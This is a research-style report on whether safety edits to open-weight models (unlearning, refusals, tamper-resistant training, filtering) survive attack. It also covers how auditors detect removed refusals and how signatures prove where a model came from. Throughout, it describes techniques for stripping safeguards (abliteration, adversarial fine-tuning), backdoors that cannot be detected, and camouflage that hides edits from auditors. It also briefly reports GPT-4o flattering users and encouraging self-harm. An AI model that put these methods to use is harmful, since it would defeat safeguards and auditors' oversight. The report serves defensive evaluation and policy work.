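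In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether fine-tuning recovers removed facts or teaches them again, without using a second model. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. For information learned in pretraining, the models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

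*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* calls knowledge concealed if a prompt or password can bring it out, and erased if no such input can. By this definition, the unlearning method RMU erases knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of it. The definition suits a model behind a company's interface, where users can't change the weights, but it is too reassuring for an open-weight model, which users can fine-tune.

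Relearning is also an imperfect test. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested unlearning methods against reference models that had learned certain facts, never learned them, or learned them and then had them suppressed. On every behavioural test, the suppressed models performed as if they had never known the facts. For models unlearned with NPO, relearning and probes of the internal activations led to opposite conclusions. The study used 48 invented people and models with fewer than 600 million parameters, so the disagreement may not carry over to larger models or real knowledge.

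A more basic problem is that a large model rarely has a counterpart that never learned the subject. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) calls a model trained from scratch without the material the ideal comparison, and says there is no other certain way to establish what knowledge a model contains. It uses questions about invented people as examples of knowledge that no model could have. An outsider could do the same, but would still need to allow for the fact that real pathogens, unlike invented people, are mentioned in ordinary text.

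### How much do refusals hold back?

With refusals, the knowledge is usually still intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much becomes available when refusals are gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), their software and the paper about it, covers ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as:

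accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests it answers

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the released model and a version stripped of its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues stripped the safeguards by fine-tuning the models or by removing the direction associated with refusal.

The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although the 70-billion-parameter version answered many more. Stripped models answered up to 95%. Their accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the developer's safety training had changed the models' willingness to answer but not their knowledge.

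The gap widened with size in both families. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of requests, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the released versions scored below 0.05. Failed refusals therefore expose more hazardous knowledge in larger models. Testing only the released versions would usually miss this, because most score low whatever their size.

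These scores probably understate the difference between small and large models. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Much of the smallest model's 55% could come from such shortcuts.

The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous requests it agrees to answer as it is on the harmless test questions. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the formula would overestimate the danger if models were less accurate on the dangerous requests. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that newer models vary in how well they resist refusal removal, with no general trend towards greater resistance.

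Removing a model's refusals can expose only the knowledge still in its weights. If the developer had also removed the pathogen knowledge, a model without refusals would give wrong or useless answers about pathogens. The outsider would have to reverse both edits, and reversing the first would not show whether the second could be reversed.

### Targeted and generic reversal compared

An outsider can try to find and remove the edit, or just train the model further. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same safety edit, so the table combines results from different models and edits.

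| | Targeted reversal | Generic reversal by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Which matrices contain the edit, and sometimes which facts it changed | The subject, to choose useful data and check the result |
| Data | None for bottom-rank approximation | Closely related text works fastest, but unrelated text can also work |
| Computing | One SVD for each edited matrix | About 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs for the longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues |
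| Damage to other abilities | Little after 15 pieces were dropped from one matrix, untested after thousands | Answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse after fine-tuning removed refusals |
| Precision | Can aim at chosen facts, but often undoes other edits too | Affects the whole model |
| Best evidence | Edits to single facts | Unlearning, circuit breakers and refusals |

Targeted reversal takes less compute where it works. Youssef and colleagues' bottom-rank method needs no training, whereas the 17-hour runs processed about 305 million tokens. Those runs were unusually long, though, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo existing safeguards. Needing that little training would not deter many people who can already run the model.

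For single facts, targeted reversal can also be much more effective than ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, bottom-rank approximation restored 59% of the original answers. In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning undid at most 8% of the successful edits. They counted an edit as undone when the original answer became more probable than the new one, an easier standard than producing the original answer.

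Knowing where an edit is can make generic fine-tuning slightly better at removing it. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2 and then fine-tuned different groups of layers. When they trained all the layers, 91% of the edits survived, compared with 58% when they trained only the edited layers and 60% when they trained only the others. They suggest that training fewer layers changes each one more, which disrupts the edits wherever those layers are. Training the edited layers instead of the others removed only about two percentage points more of the edits, and it left the model worse at the new task.

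Generic training has the stronger record on broad knowledge and refusals, because nobody seems to have tried bottom-rank approximation on either. Without having to locate the edit, Jin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to restore most of the biology score that RMU had removed from the Qwen model described in the first section.

Further training can also undo a safety edit by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may weaken the edit without knowing it was there, and then publish the retrained model. In that case, hiding the edit well is a disadvantage, because the company has no reason to check whether it survived.

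### When finding the edit still matters

Further training can't show an auditor whether a developer changed what a model says about a subject. If the model's answers change, the new training may have caused the change. The auditor needs evidence from the checkpoint as released, or a comparison with an earlier version.

Restoring the exact original weights also requires knowing the edit, ΔW, or recovering the original matrix in another way. Cheng and colleagues measured how editing and fine-tuning moved the activations of three models, and found that fine-tuning moved them further, in a direction almost at right angles to the edit's. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an edit and leave the model further from the original than it was before.

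Finding the edit matters most to someone who doesn't know what the developer wanted to hide. Someone who wants to misuse knowledge about pathogens can test for it directly. But if a developer has removed one person's address or replaced a few facts with plausible alternatives, further training won't identify what changed. The outsider would have to ask the right question and recognise that the answer given after further training was the original one. In the Laurent Cars example, someone who saw the answer change from Philadelphia to London could easily conclude that they had recovered the truth.

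## Can a developer make an edit hard to find or hard to undo?

A developer can protect an edit by hiding it, so that outsiders don't know what to look for, or by making it durable, so that knowing what was edited doesn't help them undo it. Hiding suits single facts, such as a person's address, while durability matters more for subjects that someone trying to misuse the model can guess, such as pathogen biology.

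### What cryptographers have proved about hiding

The strongest results on hiding edits are about trojans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few digits of the application, without the bank finding anything odd about the model.

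They define "undetectable" through a guessing game. A testing program D receives either an honestly trained model h or a backdoored model h′, and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

is negligible for every program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means a practical amount of time.

A dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier without being detected by testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. When the signature is valid, the component controls the output, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions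 that are easy to compute but hard to invert. However, the construction does not hide the component from someone who reads the weights, so it is of little use to a developer who publishes them.

For testers who can see every weight, the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. One of these networks classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random and trains only the w's, while a dishonest one draws the g's from a distribution that looks random but is secretly regular along one direction. Adding a secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain lattice problems, on which much of post-quantum cryptography depends. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction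 for a network with a more common activation function. Its security depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data varies slightly more than it should along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries.

### Later theory

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to language models whose weights the tester can read. Its method requires honest developers to scramble their models too, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for concealing how a program works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe such constructions as far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

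Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks and is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix compressing n numbers into m, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The trainer can then plant a secret z such that adding z to any input barely changes the output. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If that distance were 0.01, even the best possible test would be right only 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, which is that someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone who has it.

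In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to the models people download. They then add random noise to the weights they changed, and prove that distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with the same kind of noise is as hard as sparse PCA. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

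*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on hiding a backdoor. If an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn an equally accurate copy of the rule. In tests on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attacker could train a simple secret rule into the model and the defender could reconstruct it. Neither was possible with a cryptographically hard rule.

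The same argument should apply to a developer who trains refusals from labelled examples. An outsider can label new questions by checking whether the model refuses them, then use those labels to learn roughly which questions it refuses. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples, and the proof covers only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't show that anyone can detect or remove the change.

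### Why the proofs don't hide a safety edit

Every proof that a tester can't find a backdoor in the weights compares the altered model with a known population of honest ones. Such a comparison is possible for random features, whose distribution is known exactly, but nobody knows the distribution of a language model's trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which hides backdoors in modern networks, lacks a full proof for this reason and calls describing that distribution an open problem. Choudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by adding noise to a classifier to create their own reference population, but they don't prove that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from the original classifier without the noise.

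A developer could add noise to an edited language model as well, but the edit would still have to lie in a direction the proof allows. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a random direction because any secret trigger will do, whereas the direction of a safety edit is largely determined by the knowledge or behaviour it has to suppress. With ROME, for instance, anyone who guesses the subject can compute the key the edit used.

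Outsiders can also activate a safety edit by asking about its subject, whereas they would need the secret trigger to activate a backdoor. They may be unable to tell an edited model from one that never learned the subject, but none of these proofs covers that comparison.

The theorems show that no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor, but detectors may still work on the edits developers actually make. Chen and colleagues, for example, recognised RMU models from their activations more than 90% of the time. Even a perfectly hidden edit would not necessarily be permanent. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that users can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Similarly, further training can undo a safety edit even if nobody has located it.

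### Mixing decoys into an edit

Sun and colleagues propose a practical defence, subspace camouflage, against outsiders who have both the original and the edited model. Their attack, KSTER, identifies edited subjects by checking which keys lie in the directions of the difference between the two models' weights. Camouflage makes those directions point partly towards unrelated subjects.

If the columns of K are the keys of the real subjects and those of D are the keys of an equal number of decoys, the developer forms

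K̃ = K + α(‖K‖/‖D‖)D

where α sets the strength of the camouflage. For MEMIT, the developer then replaces the weight difference with

ΔW′ = ΔW K(K̃ᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹K̃ᵀC⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by K gives ΔW′K = ΔWK, so the real subjects receive the same change as before. But an outsider who analyses ΔW′ recovers the directions of K̃, not those of K.

The two-by-two edit from the first section shows the benefit and the drawback. Its key is (1, 2), C is the identity matrix, and the edit adds (5, 10) to that key's output. With (2, −1) as the decoy and α equal to 1, the mixed key is (3, 1) and the new weight difference has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). It still adds (5, 10) for the real key. The real key and the decoy now match the edit's direction equally well, with a cosine of 0.71 each, so KSTER can't distinguish the key the developer meant to edit from the decoy. However, the new edit also adds (5, 10)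 to the decoy's output, which the original edit left unchanged.

Sun and colleagues tested camouflage with batches of 100 edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact. KSTER ranked about 2,000 candidate subjects, and the table gives the average rank of the 100 that were actually edited. A perfect attack would give an average rank of 50.5, and random guessing would give about 1,000.

| Strength of camouflage, α | MEMIT, average rank | MEMIT, edits that worked | AlphaEdit, average rank | AlphaEdit, edits that worked |
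|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 95% | 51 | 94% |
| 1 | 149 | 98% | 150 | 99% |
| 5 | 394 | 96% | 399 | 100% |
| 7 | 634 | 91% | 614 | 46% |

At a camouflage strength of 5, the edits worked as well as they did without camouflage, and the real subjects were much harder to pick out. The real subjects still ranked far above chance, so the attacker could narrow the list considerably. The defence worked less well on ZsRE, where a strength of 4 raised the real subjects' average rank only to about 176 and cut MEMIT's success from 91% to 59%. For a single ROME edit on CounterFact, even a strength of 9 moved the real subject only from first place to about 17th.

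Stronger camouflage also made the model produce more false claims about the decoy subjects, as the toy example suggests. Sun and colleagues haven't tested how the damage builds up when a developer camouflages many successive edits. A long list of names for attackers to check is no substitute for camouflage, because KSTER lost at most 3% of its accuracy on uncamouflaged edits when the list grew from 2,000 names to ten million.

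Camouflage may also make an edit easier to notice for someone who has only the edited checkpoint, because a stronger edit stands out more from the rest of the matrix. In the toy example, camouflage raises the strength of the weight difference from 5 to about 7.1, and Sun and colleagues report that large values of α enlarge real updates too. Nobody seems to have tested whether the increase is large enough to matter in practice.

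### Blocking unusual tokens

Hiding an edit's direction doesn't help if a user can still get the old answer by splitting the prompt in an unusual way, as in the Toketive attack. Baser and colleagues tested a defence in which the developer runs this attack before release. The developer uses MEMIT to change the model's answer to the prompt in its normal form, searches for a split that still produces the old answer, edits the answer to that split too, and repeats.

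The study used 1,000 facts in Llama 3, each paired with a neighbouring fact that the model represents almost identically. This similarity makes collateral damage more likely than usual.

| Method | Unusual splits that recovered the old answer | Change to neighbouring facts, relative to MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0 |
| Two rounds of editing | 14% | 3.3 |
| Three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| Four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
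| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

Four rounds closed most of the leak but disturbed neighbouring facts 8.6 times as much as a single edit. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than three rounds on both measures. A developer who needs this much protection therefore loses MEMIT's main advantage, which is leaving other knowledge alone. The developer also blocks only the splits that the search finds, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with text length.

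### Training against simulated attacks

To be durable, an edit must survive whatever an outsider might do to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network at roughly the same size, with one extra layer, so that it behaves identically but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent, the basis of fine-tuning, then leaves every weight unchanged. But the theorem covers only gradient descent, and someone with the file can alter the weights in another way before fine-tuning, so this method can't make a safety edit permanent.

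Tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses simulated attacks instead. At each step, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful responses, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the real model to make the attack less successful. The loss is

L = average over attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λR(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and H measures how much the attacked copy prefers harmful responses to refusals. R penalises errors on harmless text and changes in the activations there, and λ sets its weight.

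TAR's designers reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but later researchers broke them with simple changes to the fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) then tried abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning. It finds a direction associated with refusing and projects it out of the weights. They trained their own TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B and counted a harmful request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack got a harmful answer. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the TAR model's success rate from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for the attacked model without TAR.

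TAR resisted an attacker with only one attempt better than that figure suggests. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single attack variant in advance, it succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests and 30% of requests in a second set. However, in their separate experiment with the same model and BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. This wide range suggests that TAR's protection depends heavily on how the developer trains the model and how the tester measures success.

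TAR reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It also refused 2.4% of harmless requests, up from 0.1%.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies abliteration during training. At each step, the developer computes a refusal direction for every layer, finds the layer where removing it would help an attacker most, and makes a temporary copy of the model with that direction removed. The developer then works out which update would make the copy less likely to produce harmful text and applies it to the real weights. A second loss term preserves the real model's refusals.

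| Safeguard added to Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success with fine-tuning | Attack success with abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART gave some protection against the attack used in its training and none against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, but the attacks still succeeded on at least about half of the requests. On the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, none of which it had refused before.

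Both methods are post-hoc edits, meaning they change the weights of an already trained model. They train the model to keep refusing, but it probably still has the pathogen knowledge. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust safeguards will have to remove harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

### Teaching a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate what a model does from what it could easily relearn. They first trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. The two models then behaved alike, but a little fine-tuning brought the first model's old ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning, the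 student learned the behaviour without the hidden ability.

A teacher model can retain hidden knowledge in its weights after unlearning, but a student that starts from random weights learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. If the teacher no longer produces the pathogen knowledge on the training texts, the student has little to learn it from.

Training a fresh student takes almost as much computing as pretraining a model, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They unlearned the material, partly overwrote the weights with random noise, and used distillation to repair the damage. Adding more noise made the unlearning harder to reverse but increased the computing needed for the repair. In small models that had to forget a language or some kinds of arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data,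 with 60% to 80% of the computing. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but the result that it matched perfect filtering comes from the small models.

A fully distilled student is a new set of weights trained to imitate the edited teacher, so it never contained W + ΔW. Someone who has the original can still subtract it from the student, but the result mixes the edit with all the other differences between two separately trained networks. The version with noise falls between an edit and a new model, depending on how much of the old weights remains. Unlearning may still be detectable in either version. If the teacher answers pathogen questions with nonsense and the training texts include such questions, the student may learn to do the same.

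### Leaving the material out

Filtering removes hazardous documents before pretraining, so it isn't a post-hoc edit. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The hardest fine-tuning test trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Of these methods, filtering has the strongest evidence of durability on real hazardous knowledge, although the models tested were small by current standards.

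Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on protein models showed that the effects of filtering also don't always last. Filtering is most expensive for a developer who discovers a problem late, because removing a subject from an existing model this way means pretraining it again, which is the expense that safety edits are meant to avoid.

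### Secrecy and outside auditing

A method that hides a protective edit can hide a malicious one just as well. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model and says it corrects 100 outdated facts about company directors. An auditor with both versions could use KSTER to check whether those are the subjects the developer edited. If the developer had used subspace camouflage, the weight difference would point towards decoys, and the auditor could miss a false claim about a political candidate among the corrections.

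Sun and colleagues prove that any camouflaged update is identical to an ordinary update with different keys and different changes in their values, so an auditor can't detect camouflage from the structure of the weight difference alone. The auditor could still compare how the two models behave, but camouflage can weaken that check too. At a camouflage strength of 7, an attack based only on the models' outputs identified none of the edited subjects, compared with 66% without camouflage.

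The best argument for keeping edits secret is that an attacker could compare the edited model with an older copy and find the names of people whose information the developer removed. Publishing a list of the edits would be worse, because it would identify everyone who had asked for privacy.

Hidden structure in the weights can also support some kinds of verification. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their undetectable backdoor could serve an honest developer as a mark of ownership. The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they trained the model, without revealing the secret. The proof would not show what they had edited.

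The argument for openness is that outsiders can't simply assume a developer has good intentions. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. An attack such as KSTER lets auditors at least partly check what changed between two versions of a model, and camouflage takes away much of that ability. Sun and colleagues offer camouflage as a way to protect private data, but they also suggest that policymakers consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement.

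Secrecy is easier to justify for personal data than for hazardous knowledge. Hiding an edit to pathogen biology adds little protection, but it deprives auditors of evidence about what the developer changed. Filtering and full distillation largely avoid the conflict between protection and disclosure, because a developer who uses them can say which broad subjects are missing without making those subjects much easier to restore.

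## How should models with safety edits be released and checked?

The developer in the opening case has an edited biology model ready to publish and the original on a private server. Any test that could change the developer's mind has to come before release, because publishing is irreversible. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no control over the downloaded copies.

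### What is already public?

The developer should first list every related checkpoint that outsiders can download, including the base model and older versions. If one of them contains the pathogen knowledge, the edit may still keep people from getting dangerous answers by accident, but it offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

The list should also include planned releases. If the developer makes several variants by merging a different low-rank change into the private original each time, outsiders could use Spectral DeTuning to recover the original. The developer can avoid this by making the safety edit first and building every variant from the edited checkpoint.

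If another company's open-weight model is comparable and already answers the same questions, publishing a new one adds little risk, and editing it prevents little harm. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If biology follows the same pattern, even a successful edit may delay misuse by only months, unless other developers take similar measures.

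### Testing with the edit assumed removed

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover malicious fine-tuning. Few developers report testing for it. Of the ten widely downloaded language models whose reports Casper and colleagues read, only gpt-oss came with results from adversarial fine-tuning.

The developer in the opening case can make a first estimate of the risk without attacking the edited model, because perfectly reversing the edit would restore only what the original could do. But a misuser can also train the model on material that the original never saw, so the developer needs to fine-tune both models on relevant data. For the RMU-edited Qwen model, the release decision should rest on the biology score after fine-tuning, not the much lower score straight after the edit. The Safety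 Gap Toolkit automates a similar comparison for refusals.

People who didn't design the edit should run these tests. Casper and colleagues report that designers often describe defences as surviving thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but in independent tests even the best have lasted only several hundred steps. They add that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers therefore learn more from the money, time and data an attack requires than from the number of steps.

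The tests should also check whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. If it is only suppressed, publishing the edited model is nearly the same as publishing the original. A developer who considers the original too dangerous to publish should withhold the edited model too, or offer it only through an interface.

Training a new model on filtered data is another option, but it may not work for every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can durably remove whole scientific fields, but not narrower topics or tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective.

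### Releasing in stages

A developer who is still unsure about releasing the weights can open access gradually. Offering the model through an interface first lets the developer see how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. If the interface allows fine-tuning, the developer can also see how they modify it. However, a trial that reveals no serious misuse is weak evidence of safety, because anyone planning such misuse has a reason to wait for the weights.

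Casper and colleagues also consider ways to give people partial access to a model. A developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but outsiders can easily reconstruct a small private portion, and nobody knows how much of a large model would have to be withheld. Encrypting the whole model so that people can run it without seeing its weights is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters. An ordinary interface is a more realistic intermediate stage for a large language model.

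### Can a platform tell that someone removed a model's refusals?

Once the weights are public, other people will alter them and upload their own versions. Hurtado notes that "uncensored" versions appear within days of major releases. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot benchmark in which altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. A platform reviewing such uploads has to detect that a safeguard was removed, whereas the outsider in the opening case was looking for one that had been added.

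Hurtado's audit compares an uploaded model, the candidate, with a reference model that the auditor trusts, usually the one the candidate was made from. The auditor runs 500 pairs of requests through the reference. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless request that start with the same verb and cover a similar topic, so they differ mainly in whether the model should refuse. For each layer in the middle third of the model, the auditor takes the difference between the average activations on the harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction r.

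The activation gap measures how far apart the two kinds of request lie along that direction:

gap = average over those layers of (harmful average − harmless average) · r

ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the reference

If the gap is 8 in the reference and 1 in the candidate, ρ is 0.125. ρ is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear. Dividing by the reference's gap puts models of different sizes on a common scale.

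The audit's other signal, E₁, is the rank-one energy of the weight difference, meaning its largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all its squared singular values. It is averaged over the matrices that write to the residual stream in the same layers. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 would give 9/11, or 0.82, while projecting out a single refusal direction gives 1.

The activation gap can miss a model whose refusals someone removed along several directions at once. It can also fail on reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the point where the audit reads the activations. Both kinds of edit usually have high rank-one energy, so the weight signal catches them. But the weight signal also reacts to harmless low-rank changes, which tend to leave the activation gap intact. Hurtado therefore converts each signal to a z-score, its distance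 from the average in standard deviations, and adds them:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The test covered 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmlessly modified models, including 26 ordinary fine-tunes and nine merges of several models. They came from four families: Qwen, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. In the table, AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the trojan competitions. The other columns give the results when Hurtado set the alarm threshold on three families and tested it on the fourth. Balanced accuracy averages the share of models without refusals that were caught and the share of harmless ones that were cleared.

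| Method | AUROC, all models | Altered models caught, unseen family | False alarms, unseen family | Balanced accuracy, unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Activation gap alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Rank-one energy alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Earlier activation check with a reference | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

The last row shows the second stage of the check in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, which aims to detect only some kinds of modification. Combining the signals helps, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If 100 of 10,000 uploads had lost their refusals, a check with the rates in the table would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,090 other models. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models manually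 instead of rejecting them automatically.

A safety edit could also trigger the weight signal. After Hurtado restored refusals to a model that had lost them, the model refused every harmful request in the test, compared with 12% without the restoration, but its rank-one energy was still 1.0. The 37 harmless models included none with strengthened safety, so a platform that hosts many such models might see more false alarms.

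The audit is also specific to refusals. If someone restored the pathogen knowledge to the edited biology model without changing how it refuses, the activation gap would probably change little. Hurtado didn't test whether the weight signal would reveal such a change.

The audit depends on comparing a model with the right reference, though choosing the wrong one by mistake does limited harm. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 assistant with its pretrained base instead of the original assistant, the rank-one energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the alteration. But if the reference has also lost its refusals, the two models look alike and the audit can miss the alteration in both. An owner with full access to the weights can also defeat the audit by training the model further.

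### What signatures and records can prove

Hurtado would guard against false references by accepting only models with a publisher-signed hash or an attested lineage. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the file's hash matches the signed one, the file is identical to the one the publisher signed.

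For an exact copy, the platform can answer its question by matching the hash, without analyzing the weights. A match doesn't show what happened before the signing. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) notes that this kind of check doesn't capture which datasets and alignment steps shaped a model. A signature on the edited biology model would prove where it came from, but not that the developer had edited it or that the edit worked.

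A mismatch is equally hard to interpret, because every fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that each modified version needs its own measurement and signature. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits, usually by someone other than the publisher. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy was made faithfully from the publisher's weights.

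Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two had no weight file. None of the other 198 had enough information for someone else to rebuild the file bit for bit, although 148 had source material that others could obtain. Every repository lacked details of the computing environment, which can change the result through tiny differences in arithmetic.

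This problem looks fixable. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied settings that the publishers hadn't recorded and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one type of processor. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested and worsened perplexity by only 0.06%. Rebuilding a file exactly shows that nobody altered it during quantization, but it can't reveal a problem in the weights that the publisher signed.

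Attested lineage uses signed records of the steps between files. Each record contains the hash of the input checkpoint, a description of the change and the hash of the result. *Atlas* (2025) links such records into a chain from each version of a model back to its origins. For the biology model, the chain could run from the base model to the original biology model and then to the edited checkpoint.

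Publishing a hash of the original model would commit the developer to one particular file without revealing its weights. An auditor with confidential access could later confirm that they had received that file, subtract it from the release and examine the edit. An outsider who had reconstructed the original exactly could also use the hash to confirm the result, though it would not help them find the weights.

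A signed record proves who made a claim about a step but doesn't prove that the claim is true. An auditor can check the claim by repeating the step, or the developer can use trusted hardware that signs a record of which program ran on which inputs. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the developer left certain data out of training without revealing the rest of the data. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs still require too much computation for training runs on billions of parameters, and that many safety methods are hard to define precisely enough to prove. Even a complete and accurate lineage would not show how well an edit resists fine-tuning.

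### Should the developer disclose the edit?

Announcing a safety edit helps people who build on the model. A company that fine-tunes it would know to repeat the safety tests before publishing the result. A medical researcher who gets a poor answer about a virus would know that the developer had deliberately weakened the model on that subject. The main objection is that misusers would also learn from the announcement that there may be something to recover, but they can find that out with a little fine-tuning anyway.

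Developers have more reason to announce an edit if it replaces true information with false. Casper and colleagues describe proposals to give models incorrect beliefs about hazardous procedures. Users can see a refusal, but they could mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary answer and rely on it.

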